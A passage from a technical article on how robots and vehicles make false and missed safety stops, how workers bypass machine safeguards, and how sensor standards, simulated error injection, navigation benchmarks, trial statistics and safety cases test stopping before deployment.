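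Complaints fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022, which may account for much of the fall. But complaints had also risen with news coverage and the opening of the inquiry, so they are a poor measure of how often the cars braked. NHTSA cited the low demonstrated hazard in closing the case, but said that closing it did not rule out a defect.

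Trucks have a worse record. NHTSA has been investigating false emergency braking on Freightliner and Western Star trucks since 2023. The agency has reviewed hundreds of reports, of which 24 involve a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death, according to Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*. The reports do not establish that the braking caused every crash.

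Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article on the agency's braking rules, describes cases in which the truck came to a complete stop in its lane. By the same calculation, when a truck stops from 25 m/s and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap between them shrinks by about 38 metres, nearly three times the Tesla figure. If the vehicle behind is heavily loaded and brakes less sharply, it needs more room. In Bouferroum and colleagues' simulations, a following car hit a car that had stopped for an obstacle that wasn't there.

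A vehicle can stop unnecessarily even when its radar measures distance correctly. In November 2026, Paccar recalled more than 6,000 Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks because their software could lose the radar's settings and revert to a default mounting position, farther to the left than the real one. This kind of error shifts objects sideways on the software's map, so a vehicle in the next lane can appear to be in the truck's path. Paccar had received eight reports and knew of no injuries. It estimated that 0.1 per cent of the recalled trucks, or about six, have the fault.

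A misplaced sensor can also cause a late stop. FleetOwner's *Recall Roundup* describes 55 Altec vehicles whose front radar had moved without anyone recalibrating the braking system, which could delay braking. Similarly, if someone remounts the storeroom robot's camera 20 cm to one side and doesn't update the software, shelves 45 cm from the robot's flanks appear to be 25 cm away on one side and 65 cm away on the other.

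NHTSA still plans to require automatic braking in new cars despite such faults, but it delayed the requirement from 2029 to 2031, saying that the technology had not progressed as expected. Its administrator also said that the systems already on the road prevent countless crashes.

### When people switch the safeguard off

A driver can override an unnecessary stop by pressing the accelerator. To avoid such stops, a factory worker may tape over a switch or remove a guard, which is riskier because the protection is then missing when someone needs it.

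*Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), a study by German accident insurers, surveyed about 1,000 safety experts and examined the use of about 200 machines. According to KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), the study found that people had temporarily or permanently bypassed about 37 per cent of protective devices, on newer machines as well as obsolete ones.

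A later survey, DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, questioned 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them safety specialists. On average, they estimated that workers bypass safeguards on 27.2 per cent of machines, 17.2 per cent temporarily and 10 per cent permanently. Permanent bypassing is especially dangerous because it also puts people at risk who don't know about it. The total is lower than in 2006, but this doesn't establish a decline because the earlier study counted devices in metalworking and the later one counted machines in many industries.

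The type of safeguard makes a large difference.

| Safeguard | Respondents who said workers bypass it often or constantly |
|---|---|
| Movable guards, such as interlocked doors | 45.4% |
| Fixed guards, such as fences | 32.1% |
| Devices without a barrier, such as light beams and pressure mats | 14.9% |

DGUV explains that devices without a barrier usually disturb the work less. This benefits sensors that stop a robot only when someone approaches, but a camera that also stops the robot for shelves and shadows could lose that advantage.

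The survey had no question about false stops, so the link between them and bypassing safeguards is an inference from its other results. Workers bypass safeguards most often when they need to find and fix faults, which 63.3 per cent of respondents named, followed by setting up and repairing machines. In each case, the safeguard slows or prevents the job. Hofmann (2022), in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, likewise reports that workers come to see a safeguard that gets in their way as harassment. A robot that stops needlessly several times an hour would give workers a similar reason to bypass its safeguard.

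Discipline alone seems unlikely to stop people bypassing safeguards. Half of the respondents knew of a case in which a supervisor was aware of the bypassing, and 21.3 per cent said the manufacturer's own staff had done it. About a quarter said bypassing had caused an accident. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) gives an estimate of about 10,000 work injuries a year in Germany from bypassed safeguards. The respondents were recruited through safety fairs, seminars and social media, so they may not be typical, and the percentages rest on their impressions. But the problem does not seem rare, since half of them reported an accident or a near miss.

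Bypassing the safety layer can reverse the effect of a cautious setting. With the noisy sensor described earlier, raising the margin from 0.2 to 0.3 metres cut missed readings from 2.3 to 0.13 per cent but caused many more false triggers. Suppose the extra stops lead staff to switch the safety layer off for part of each shift, and people approach the robot just as often while it is off. Once it is off for more than about 2.2 per cent of the time, or ten minutes in an eight-hour shift, the system misses more people than it would with the smaller margin and no bypassing.

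When DGUV asked what would prevent bypassing, 72.4 per cent chose smarter safeguards, such as cameras that can tell people from machines.

### Where a false stop is cheap

People usually answer complaints about false stops by saying that a few lost seconds are trivial beside an injury. This is right if lost time is the only harm. Suppose a company considers a serious injury as bad as 10,000 hours of lost robot work. A robot that loses five seconds per false stop would need 7.2 million false stops to do as much harm. At 20 an hour, that would take 41 years of continuous operation.

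If a stop can itself injure someone, an unnecessary one risks more than lost time. If one false stop in 100,000 causes a serious injury, a robot that makes 20 false stops an hour would cause an injury every 5,000 hours on average, or about every seven months of continuous running, and that injury would matter far more than the lost time.

The robot should still act on a credible reading despite this risk. If stopping carries a one in 100,000 risk of injury, the robot should stop whenever continuing is more likely than that to cause an equally serious injury. A humanoid that detects what may be a person a metre away should stop. The risk does justify spending more on sensors that produce fewer false detections, and on gentler responses such as slowing down early or walking around the obstacle.

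The machines that can stop unnecessarily with little harm are therefore mainly slow and stable, with solid loads. Cobot's wheeled robots, which push carts through hospitals at walking speed, fit this description if the carts carry linen, but less well if they carry open containers of hot soup. Location also matters. The storeroom robot can safely wait in the middle of an aisle, but if it stops on a forklift route or in the doorway of a fire exit, it gets in everyone else's way. A designer can mark such places on the robot's map and program the robot to wait for a clear path before entering, which makes it less likely to have to stop there.

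## How stopping is tested before deployment

Before a robot starts work, its maker needs to know how often it will stop unnecessarily and how often it will fail to stop for a person. Engineers usually test the sensor alone first, then measure how the whole robot stops, and simulate errors that are rare or too dangerous to stage. Researchers also use navigation benchmarks to test agents that choose their own movements. Most of these tests put an obstacle in front of the robot and check that it reacts, so they detect missed stops much more readily than unnecessary ones.

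### Testing the sensor

The main standard for safety laser scanners is IEC 61496-3, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) revised in August 2025. It applies to devices that send out near-infrared light and use the reflection to locate a person or part of a person. The detection zone can be flat or three-dimensional.

The standard defines a scanner's detection capability as its ability to detect specified test pieces in the detection zone. A test piece is a standard object of fixed size and reflectance. For a flat zone, it is a cylinder as wide as the smallest object that the maker says the scanner can detect. The standard covers diameters from 30 to 200 mm.

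Acktar's *Safety Scanner calibration*, a product page from a company that makes coatings for test pieces, gives more detail. Its figures come from the European version of an older edition, which requires the cylinder to be at least 200 mm long and specifies three surfaces:

- Black, which reflects 1.6 to 2.0 per cent of the scanner's light.
- White, which reflects 80 to 90 per cent.
- Retroreflective, like the strips on a high-visibility vest, which sends light back towards its source. It must return at least 330 candelas per lux per square metre when the light arrives at 5 degrees.

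At the same distance, the white surface returns about 47 times as much light as the black one. Returning light weakens with the square of the distance, so a black cylinder at 1 metre returns about as much light as a white one at 6.9 metres, and the scanner has to measure both correctly.

The black test piece represents dark clothing. The 2008 edition of the standard warns that a scanner may miss objects darker than those the standard considers, as well as mirror-like objects that scatter less light than the test piece. A scanner that meets the standard could therefore still miss some objects in a storeroom, such as a polished chair leg.

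Testers also check detection under difficult conditions. The 2025 edition includes tests with incandescent light, light reflected from the background, multipath reflections, and a second scanner of the same design facing the first or beside it. The 2008 edition also included tests with flashing light and with foil covering the scanner's window to imitate an even layer of dirt.

All these tests mainly check whether the scanner still detects the test piece, so a scanner that also detects things that aren't there could do well. The standard also allows some unnecessary detections in a tolerance zone just outside the detection zone. Individual readings vary, so a scanner can reliably detect a cylinder at the edge of the detection zone only if it sometimes responds to objects slightly beyond it. A shelf in the tolerance zone can therefore stop the robot even when the scanner is working as specified.

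An annex covers how persistence filters, which can require up to 50 measurements in a row, affect detection. If a scanner must detect a person with 99.99 per cent probability and needs ten detections in a row, each measurement must succeed 99.999 per cent of the time.

The standard leaves out much of what newer robots use. It does not cover outdoor use or complex classification of objects, such as telling a person from a cart. It also excludes devices that rely on light they don't emit, which rules out ordinary stereo cameras and predicted depth. Two technical specifications, IEC TS 62998-1 (2019) and IEC TS 62998-3 (2023), deal more generally with safety-related sensors that protect people, and the second covers sensor technologies and algorithms.

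ISO 3691-4 (ISO, 2023) sets safety requirements, and ways to verify them, for complete driverless industrial trucks, including autonomous mobile robots. The storeroom robot would fall under this standard if it carried goods in a warehouse.

### Measuring how the whole robot stops

A robot can stop too late even if its scanner passes every test. To measure the whole stopping sequence, a tester can mark distances on the floor, move a target into the detection zone and film both the target and the robot with a high-speed camera. The stopping distance is how far the robot travels from when the target enters the zone until the robot comes to rest.

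Measuring at two speeds shows where the distance comes from. If the robot moves at speed v, reacts in time T and brakes at a steady rate a, its stopping distance d is:

d = vT + v² / (2a)

Dividing by v gives:

d / v = T + v / (2a)

Measurements at two speeds let the tester solve for both T and a. The table applies this to the storeroom robot when it is empty, when it is heavily loaded and when its software is slow.

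| Condition | Distance at 0.5 m/s | Distance at 1.0 m/s | Reaction time | Deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.16 m | 0.45 m | 0.2 s | 2 m/s² |
| Heavy load | 0.23 m | 0.70 m | 0.2 s | 1 m/s² |
| Slow software | 0.31 m | 0.75 m | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² |

The loaded robot needs a longer trigger distance than the robot with slow software, even though it travels slightly less far while stopping from 1.0 m/s. It takes 1.2 seconds to stop instead of 1.0, so an approaching person has more time to walk towards it. Before allowances, the separation formula gives 2.62 metres for the loaded robot and 2.35 metres for the one with slow software. A tester who records only stopping distance would wrongly conclude that the robot with slow software needs the longer trigger distance.

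The tester then repeats the measurements on every floor the robot will use, with its heaviest load and with targets that approach from the front, the side and an angle between them. A target approaching from the side may enter the camera's view late, which gives the robot less warning. As with ISO 13855, the worst measurement is the sensible one to use, not the average.

These tests show little about false stops, because testers usually run them in a clear hall where nothing else could trigger the sensor. *Sensor-Based Virtual Fences for Industrial Robot Safety* (Abo Saleh, Grahn and colleagues, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, tested for both kinds of error, with very different results.

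In one study, researchers placed four low-cost lidars around an industrial robot arm to replace its fence. The lidars scanned a horizontal plane 15 to 20 cm above the floor. The software recorded the distance to walls and other fixed objects in every direction beforehand. It ordered a stop if more than three of the 12 readings in a data packet were inside the stop zone. To avoid stopping for the fixed objects, it ignored readings unless they were shorter than the recorded distance by a set margin, for example 6 cm.

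Abo Saleh and colleagues had a person walk into the slow zone ten times and the stop zone ten times, and the system detected every intrusion. But they also counted 601 false triggers in one 20-minute recording, or about one every two seconds, so often that the arm would hardly have moved.

False triggers were more common with larger zones and when more parts of the system were running. A larger zone in a small room includes more of the walls, and the lidar's stated accuracy of 4.5 cm is not much smaller than a 6 cm margin, so ordinary noise could have caused some of the false triggers.

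Frequent false triggers can also make a detection test look better than it is. Suppose a system triggers at random once every two seconds on average, and a tester counts any trigger within two seconds of a person entering as a detection. The system would pass 63 per cent of the time even if it never detected anyone. The Chalmers system reported the angle and distance of each detected object, which a tester could use to rule out such coincidences.

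The thesis also shows why a response time measured in software is too short to use in the separation formula. The software took an average of 10 milliseconds to send a stop message after lidar data arrived, but this leaves out the time before the rotating beam reaches the person. A lidar that turns ten times a second can take up to 100 milliseconds to reach them. Abo Saleh and colleagues assumed that someone might stumble towards the robot at 4 m/s, which would carry them up to 0.4 metres in that time.

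The arm moved only in simulation, so the researchers estimated its stopping time from the data sheet, at 0.1 seconds. They calculated that the stop zone should extend 2.5 metres, but the room was too small to test beyond 2.0 metres. The results are useful evidence about detection and false triggers with these lidars, but they do not show that a real arm would stop in time.

### Adding errors in simulation

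Some errors are too rare to wait for and too dangerous to stage with people. In a simulator, an engineer knows every true distance and can corrupt the depth map before the robot's software receives it:

- For noise, the engineer adds a different random amount to each pixel.
- For bias, the engineer multiplies every distance by the same factor, such as 0.9.
- For dropouts, the engineer deletes single pixels, patches or whole frames.
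- For delay, the engineer holds each frame in a queue and releases it late.
- For a phantom obstacle, the engineer overwrites a patch with a shorter distance. Overwriting a real object with the distance of the background makes it disappear.

The engineer then runs the same scene with and without the error and compares the results. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) did this 18,356 times with a simulated car that had to cross a junction between five other vehicles. They corrupted the list of vehicle positions that the car's perception software passed to its controller. This method works with any sensor, but it does not imitate how a particular sensor fails.

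The table gives the odds of a collision relative to runs without injected errors, in which the odds were only about 1 to 100.

| Injected error | What the software did | Odds of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | Deleted one crossing vehicle | 5.20 times |
| Blind region | Deleted all vehicles in a sector 40 to 60 degrees wide | 4.92 times |
| Wrong direction | Rotated the vehicles' positions by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.52 times |
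| Phantom vehicle | Added a vehicle that did not exist | 2.23 times |
| Delay | Delivered positions about 0.29 or 0.58 seconds late | 1.81 times |
| Wrong distance | Multiplied all distances to the junction by one random factor between 0 and 2 | 1.46 times, not statistically significant |

Missing vehicles were the most dangerous. Phantom vehicles also made collisions more likely, presumably because the car changed its speed to avoid them and reached the junction at a worse moment. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of a collision, while a delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect.

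Some results depended heavily on the scene. Rotating positions 25 degrees to the right raised the odds of a collision sevenfold, but no rotation to the left had a significant effect. Nascimento and colleagues attribute this to features of the junction, such as the direction of traffic. An error that appears harmless in a test with a single layout could therefore be dangerous in another.

The overall odds understate the effect of an error when one occurs. In half of the test conditions, a single random draw at the start of each run determined whether the software injected the error, with a probability between 1 and 50 per cent. About 82 per cent of those runs therefore contained no error but still counted as runs with errors.

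This causes a problem for the study's second measure, the smallest distance between the car and another vehicle. In the same conditions, the average distance fell by 1.73 metres from a baseline of 8.62 metres. If only 18 per cent of the runs contained an error, the distance in those runs would have to fall by about 9.5 metres, more than the baseline itself. Something else must have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision results are more believable because the odds of a collision rose with the probability of an error, from no significant change at 1 per cent to 8.53 times the baseline odds at 50 per cent.

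Nascimento and colleagues analysed collisions and distances but not unnecessary stops. Their simulated car could halt indefinitely if it found no safe gap, so they could have counted these halts in the same runs.

#### Whether injected errors resemble real ones

Random noise is the easiest error to inject into a depth map, but it does not closely resemble the errors that cause the most trouble. Suppose a shelf 4.0 metres away fills the storeroom robot's view, and the robot stops if any pixel reads below 1.9 metres. The table compares three kinds of error at 30 frames per second.

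| Injected error | Average error | False triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise in each pixel, with a standard deviation of 10 per cent | 8% | About 42 a minute |
| One random factor for the whole frame, with the same standard deviation | 8% | About one in five days |
| A patch with 2 per cent of the pixels that always reads 1.7 m | 1.2% | Every frame |

The patch has by far the smallest average error but does the most harm. A filter that requires two neighbouring bad pixels before stopping the robot would remove nearly all the false triggers from independent noise but none of those from the patch. A robot could therefore pass a noise test and still stop unnecessarily in front of a wire shelf.

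A more realistic method uses errors from a real depth model. Huang, Wang and colleagues did this by giving their building-search agents predicted depth. But the model made its predictions from simulated images, so the test could not include errors that arise only with real lenses and lighting.

Engineers can record depth maps in the building where the robot will work, measure the true distances separately and replay the recordings through the safety software. The recorded camera keeps moving even after the software orders a stop, so engineers can test whether and when the software gives that order but not what happens afterwards.

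### Collisions hidden inside successful runs

The usual test of language-guided agents has them follow written directions through a simulated building. An agent succeeds if it makes a task stop within three metres of the goal. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) tested six agents on 1,839 routes to find out how often the agents hit something on the way.

In the standard version of this test, an agent that drives into a wall at an angle slides along it and keeps going. Pham and colleagues ran every route once with sliding and once without it, so that an agent that hit an obstacle in the second version stayed where it was.

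| Agent | Success with sliding | Successful runs with contact | Success with sliding and no contact | Success without sliding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5% | 56.8% | 29.2% | 31.4% |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 41.7% | 37.7% | 50.5% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% | 40.2% | 34.0% | 41.5% |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 38.5% | 34.4% | 27.7% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 40.9% | 17.8% | 12.1% |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 41.5% | 12.9% | 10.4% |

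OmniNav had the highest success rate but fell to fourth place when only runs without contact counted. In successful runs with contact, the first contact typically came about a third to nearly half of the way through the route. On a second set of longer routes, the share of ETP-R1's successful runs that involved contact rose to 79.1 per cent.

Test results also depend on how the tester detects collisions. Some software records a collision only if the agent fails to move. When sliding is allowed, an agent usually still moves after contact, so this method wrongly classified 78 to 88 per cent of the runs with contact as collision-free.

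In this simulator, a contact is any commanded movement that the building's map cuts short. A light brush against a door frame counts the same as driving straight into a table, and there are no moving people to hit. The percentages therefore measure how often agents touch things but not how often they would injure someone.

Pham and colleagues also tested a simple guard that requires no changes to the agents themselves. It uses a depth map to block any forward movement that would bring the agent's body within 5 cm of an obstacle or repeat a movement that has already failed. The guard then turns the agent towards a clear direction and returns control to it. Without sliding, this removed 62 to 98 per cent of the steps that caused contact and raised success rates by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points.

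Most of the extra successes came from freeing agents that had become stuck. To avoid trapping an agent behind false obstacles, the guard lets movements through after it has blocked three in a row because of the depth map. This is reasonable for navigation in an empty building, but a safety stop that allowed movement after three blocked attempts would be useless. When the guard stored obstacles from the last eight depth frames, ETP-R1's contacts fell further, but its success rate dropped from 57.4 to 55.2 per cent. Pham and colleagues link this drop to false obstacles that stayed in memory after they left the camera's view.

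#### The same kind of test on a real robot

A real robot cannot slide through a collision as easily as a simulated one. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two systems on a wheeled robot in ten places, including a library, a café, homes and a garden. JanusVLN chose each movement from ordinary camera images. CLASH chose points to head for, and separate software drove the robot to them using a lidar and a map. Each system made 100 runs, and a run ended as soon as the robot hit something.

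| Result | JanusVLN | CLASH |
|---|---|---|
| Success in simulation | 61% | 66% |
| Success on the real robot | 22% | 51% |
| Real runs with a collision | 51% | 7% |

Part of the drop in success from simulation to reality may come from the stricter rule on contact. If the agents in Pham and colleagues' test had failed at their first contact, their success rates would have fallen from 56 to 68 per cent to between 29 and 38 per cent, with no change in the building or the camera. JanusVLN was not one of those agents, but its simulated successes could also include runs with contact. The real scenes were also harder to interpret because they had more motion blur and lens flare than the simulated ones.

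The comparison supports giving a robot a measured map of its surroundings, but it does not show how much the lidar contributed, because CLASH also had a 360-degree camera while JanusVLN's camera faced forwards. Wang and colleagues point out that an obstacle can leave a forward-facing camera's view as the robot approaches, and the model may then treat the space as free.

CLASH avoided collisions in eight of the ten places. In the other two, the robot hit steps that were below the plane its lidar scanned, and the map had marked them as open floor. A scanner mounted at the same height could pass every test that places a cylinder in its detection zone and still miss those steps.

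Neither benchmark counts false stops. An agent that halted every few metres for no reason would lose points only if it ran out of time or gave up, so a good score doesn't show that a robot can work through a shift without interruption.

### A test plan for the storeroom robot

Suppose the storeroom robot is almost ready for use. It is 0.6 metres wide, drives at up to 1.0 m/s and monitors a strip 0.8 metres wide that extends 1.9 metres ahead. Its maker needs to measure false stops per hour of driving and missed stops per approach separately.

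The false-stop and missed-stop rates need different denominators because a false stop can happen whenever the robot is moving, while a missed stop can happen only when there is something to stop for. A combined score would also reward a robot that never moved, since it would have no missed stops, or one with its safety layer switched off, since it would have no false stops.

The tester needs to know the true distance to every object without relying on the robot's own sensor. A motion-tracking system that follows markers on the robot and the test objects would work, even beside glass and mirrors, where a second lidar might produce the same errors as the robot's. The robot should record which component triggered each stop, so that the tester can tell safety stops from task stops.

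#### Counting false stops

A false stop is any safety stop that occurs while nothing is in the monitored strip. The robot first drives its normal routes for several shifts, with nobody near its path. It then spends a few hours in each of the following scenes, which the tester arranges to make distant objects appear near.

| Scene | Arrangement | Likely cause of a false stop |
|---|---|---|
| Wire shelving | Upright bars 7 cm apart, 2.5 to 6 m ahead | Wrong stereo match |
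| Distant bright object | Reflective vest just beyond the time-of-flight camera's unambiguous range | Phase wrapping |
| Printed cartons | Stack that fills most of the view, 3 to 5 m ahead | Wrong scale in predicted depth |
| Glass or mirror | Panel beside a turn, with a carton reflected into the robot's path | Phantom obstacle |
| Narrow gap | Two chairs 1.0 m apart, with a wall behind them | False points along the edges |

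The positions matter as much as the objects. When a stereo camera matches each bar of a shelf to its neighbour, the apparent distance is:

true distance × B / (B + w)

A stereo camera can misjudge the distance to wire shelving by matching a bar in one image to the neighbouring bar in the other. If the lenses are 5 cm apart and the bars 7 cm apart, this error makes the shelf appear at five-twelfths of its true distance. A shelf 4.5 metres away appears to be just under 1.9 metres away and stops the robot, but at 5 metres it appears to be about 2.1 metres away and does not. A tester who tried only 5 metres would wrongly conclude that wire shelving doesn't cause false stops. The robot should therefore drive towards each object from several metres away, then repeat the run at a different time of day so that the sunlight changes.

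The tester also has to decide what counts as one stop. Pham and colleagues found that their guard sometimes split one long contact into several short ones, so the number of contacts could rise while the total time in contact fell. Similarly, if a robot restarts and halts ten times for the same phantom obstacle, the tester could count ten stops or one. Recording both the number of separate obstacles and the total time lost avoids the problem.

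Results from each scene can then be combined according to how often the robot will meet it. The figures in this example are invented.

| Scene | False stops per hour | Share of working time | Contribution per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 0.1 | 60% | 0.06 |
| Printed cartons | 2 | 25% | 0.50 |
| Wire shelving | 30 | 10% | 3.00 |
| Glass partition | 12 | 5% | 0.60 |
| Total | | 100% | 4.16 |

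The robot spends a tenth of its time around wire shelving, which causes nearly three-quarters of its false stops. If the maker had tested only on open floor, it would have expected one false stop every ten hours instead of about four an hour. Based on the table, hanging a plain sheet behind the bars or routing the robot down another aisle could be an inexpensive remedy.

#### Counting missed stops

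For these tests, a motorised sled carries a dummy towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. A missed stop is any approach in which the dummy reaches the robot before the robot is still. The tester uses ordinary clothes first, then changes one thing at a time:

- A shirt with vertical stripes just under 4 cm apart could make a stereo camera place the dummy too far away.
- Trousers that reflect less than 2 per cent of infrared light may return too little for a reading.
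- An outstretched arm puts the dummy's hand well ahead of its legs, which may be all that a low scanner detects.
- A frozen depth map, which the tester triggers during the approach, shows whether the robot notices that its camera has failed.

Five versions of the dummy, three directions of approach, two robot speeds and two loads make 60 combinations. Testing each combination ten times takes 600 approaches, or about 30 hours at three minutes each. That is enough to expose serious faults, but not to prove that missed stops are very rare.

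The robot also drives towards fixed obstacles that sensors tend to miss or register as farther away than they are. These include a closed glass door with an open room behind it, a mirrored wall, a bare table and a low step. The tester can replace the glass with a light acrylic sheet, and the table and step with foam copies, so that a missed stop does no damage.

If the robot makes a false stop before the dummy enters the monitored strip, the tester should discard that trial and repeat it. Otherwise, a robot that often makes false stops would appear very good at stopping for people.

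The tester should also record the gap left once the robot has stopped. If a dummy approaches from the front and the robot reacts at exactly 1.9 metres, the gap should be about 0.33 metres. If ten approaches all ended with a gap of 5 cm, each would count as a success, even though something had used up nearly all of the robot's allowances.

Suppose the maker reduces the trigger distance from 1.9 to 1.6 metres to prevent false stops. The wire shelf would then stop the robot from 3.8 metres away instead of 4.6, causing somewhat fewer false stops. But the gap left in front of an approaching person would shrink from 0.33 metres to 0.03, and a distance reading 4 cm too long would cause a collision. The maker therefore has to repeat both the approach tests and the driving tests after any change to the trigger distance, the filters or the depth software.

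## How much test evidence is enough, and what standards and law require

Suppose the storeroom robot stops in time in all 600 approaches of its test. It could still miss stops in ordinary use, because a robot that misses a small share of approaches can get through 600 of them by luck. If every approach has the same chance p of a missed stop, independently of the others, the chance of n clean approaches is:

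(1 − p)ⁿ

If a robot fails on 0.5 per cent of approaches, it has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 600 without a failure. After 600 approaches with no failures, 0.5 per cent is therefore the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, because a robot with a higher rate would get this result less than one time in 20. For n approaches with no failures, the bound is close to 3/n once n reaches a few dozen.

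| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on missed stops | Time at three minutes per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Half an hour |
| 60 | 4.9% | 3 hours |
| 299 | 1% | 15 hours |
| 600 | 0.5% | 30 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,500 hours |

Kulkarni and colleagues' caged humanoid completed 60 runs without a collision, which therefore rules out only collision rates above about 5 per cent. The first row matters for the storeroom test, which repeats each combination of dummy, direction, speed and load ten times. A robot that missed one in five dummies in dark trousers would still have about an 11 per cent chance of missing none in ten trials.

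A single missed stop raises the number of trials needed to support a 1 per cent bound on the miss rate from 299 to 473. Repeating the 299 trials instead and reporting only a set with no misses would overstate the evidence, because a robot that misses 1 per cent of approaches has a 14 per cent chance of producing at least one such set in three attempts.

If people cross the robot's path 20 times an hour, a bound of 0.5 per cent on missed stops still allows one every ten hours. To show that the robot misses no more than one stop in a 2,000-hour working year, the tester would need 120,000 approaches without a miss, which would take 6,000 hours at the same rate.

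### Performance levels

Standards for control systems set limits per hour instead of per approach. ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions in five performance levels, from a to e, by their dangerous failure rate, which is the expected number of failures per hour that leave the function unable to act when needed. The last column applies the 3/n rule to hours.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours, fewer than | Failure-free hours needed to show this by testing |
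|---|---|---|
| a | 100 | 30,000 |
| b | 10 | 300,000 |
| c | 3 | 1 million |
| d | 1 | 3 million |
| e | 0.1 | 30 million |

ISO's 2011 robot standard required performance level d by default. To demonstrate it, one robot would need to run continuously for 342 years, or a fleet of 100 robots would need to work 20 hours a day for about four years.

Even three million hours without a failure would be convincing only if the trials were independent and nothing important changed afterwards. Ten approaches with the same dummy in the same light may provide little more evidence than one. A common approximation corrects for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the 600 approaches are equivalent to about 109 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from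 0.5 to 2.7 per cent.

The same robot can miss more stops at a new site because it encounters different conditions there. Suppose it fails to stop for 2 per cent of people who approach from behind glass but stops for everyone else. If one encounter in a thousand involves glass at the test site and one in five does at the customer's, the overall rate of missed stops rises 200-fold, from 0.002 to 0.4 per cent.

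Frequent software updates are an even bigger problem. If the fleet of 100 robots receives new depth software every month, each version accumulates only about 60,000 hours. If no failures occur, those hours support an upper bound of 50 failures per million hours, which is 50 times the limit for level d. Hours from earlier versions still count if engineers can show that the update did not change anything the safety stop relies on. This is a good reason to keep the safety layer separate from the software that plans the task.

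### Arguing from components

Engineers therefore estimate how often each component fails, work out the consequences, and design the system so that the stop still works when the likely failures occur. They rarely try to prove a performance level by testing the whole robot.

Suppose one complete channel, from the sensor to the brakes, fails dangerously once in 30 years on average. A designer can add a second channel that can also stop the robot on its own, and self-diagnosis that halts the robot when it finds a fault. The table gives simplified averages over a 20-year life, assuming that 2 per cent of each channel's failures disable both channels at once.

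| Design | Dangerous failures per million hours | Level the rate would allow |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 3.8 | b |
| Two channels, no self-diagnosis | 1.4 | c |
| Two channels, daily self-diagnosis that finds 90% of faults | 0.3 | d |

A second channel helps less without self-diagnosis, because the first can fail unnoticed in its third year and leave the robot dependent on the second for the next 17 years. In the best design, about a quarter of the remaining failure rate comes from events that disable both channels, such as a power surge. A third identical channel would do little to reduce these failures.

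A low calculated rate isn't enough by itself. Clara Vu wrote in The Robot Report, as chief technology officer of Veo Robotics, that no single hardware failure in the company's safety system could be allowed to cause an unsafe situation. Its developers also had to trace every requirement to a test, including for software from other companies. Veo's system, FreeMove, monitors a robot's work area with time-of-flight cameras. Each camera has two imagers that view the same scene, so the software can compare their images pixel by pixel and detect a fault in either imager.

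### When the sensor works and the reading is wrong

Comparing two imagers does not help if both receive the same misleading light. The storeroom robot's original false stop involved no broken component, nor does a missed stop caused by a striped shirt or a glass door. Self-diagnosis would not detect these errors, and the calculation in the table has no term for them.

Perception errors can easily cause more missed stops than hardware failures do. Suppose a camera in perfect condition overestimates the distance to one person in a million by enough to cause a missed stop. With 20 encounters an hour, that is 20 missed stops per million hours, or 20 times the limit for level d. A manufacturer could truthfully state that its controller meets level d even though the complete robot misses people much more often than that limit allows.

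The car industry has a standard for this problem, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". Engineers who follow it look for triggering conditions, circumstances that make a working system behave dangerously. They then improve the system, restrict where people may use it, or show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They also search for unknown triggering conditions, for example through long trials on real roads.

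For the storeroom robot, the striped shirt is a known triggering condition. The designer could add an ultrasonic sensor, or the storeroom could issue plain overalls. Unknown conditions are harder to address, but the Good–Turing estimate gives a rough idea of what share of future errors will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds of error seen exactly once by the total number of errors. If a log contains 500 errors and ten kinds appear only once, about 2 per cent of future errors will be of a new kind. The estimate assumes that conditions stay the same and that the log is complete, but a robot that fails to detect a person is unlikely to log the error.

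ISO 21448 covers road vehicles, so a robot maker can borrow its method but cannot claim that the standard applies. IEC TS 62998-1, the technical specification for sensors that protect people, is more relevant to the storeroom. It extends the analysis from component faults to how dependably a sensor detects people in the conditions its maker specifies, and it covers combinations of sensors. The sensor maker still has to specify those conditions honestly, since "indoor use" would include both an empty hall and a room full of wire shelving.

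#### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, based on this evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a broad claim into narrower ones and attaches evidence to each. Part of the storeroom robot's case might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | Change that would reopen the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware faults rarely disable the stop | Component analysis, with 0.3 dangerous failures per million hours | A different controller or brake |
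| The sensors detect people in this storeroom | Clean approach tests and an analysis of triggering conditions | A glass partition or new work clothes |
| The robot stops within the distance allowed | Worst stopping distance on each floor with the heaviest load | A heavier load or a polished floor |
| The robot runs the software that the maker tested | Record of installed versions | Any update |

The last column is probably the most useful, because the operator can use it to see when evidence has expired. A safety case can still be persuasive when the robot is unsafe, since the people who write it choose the evidence. An independent assessor should look for the claim with the weakest support, which will usually be the second one for a camera-based stop.

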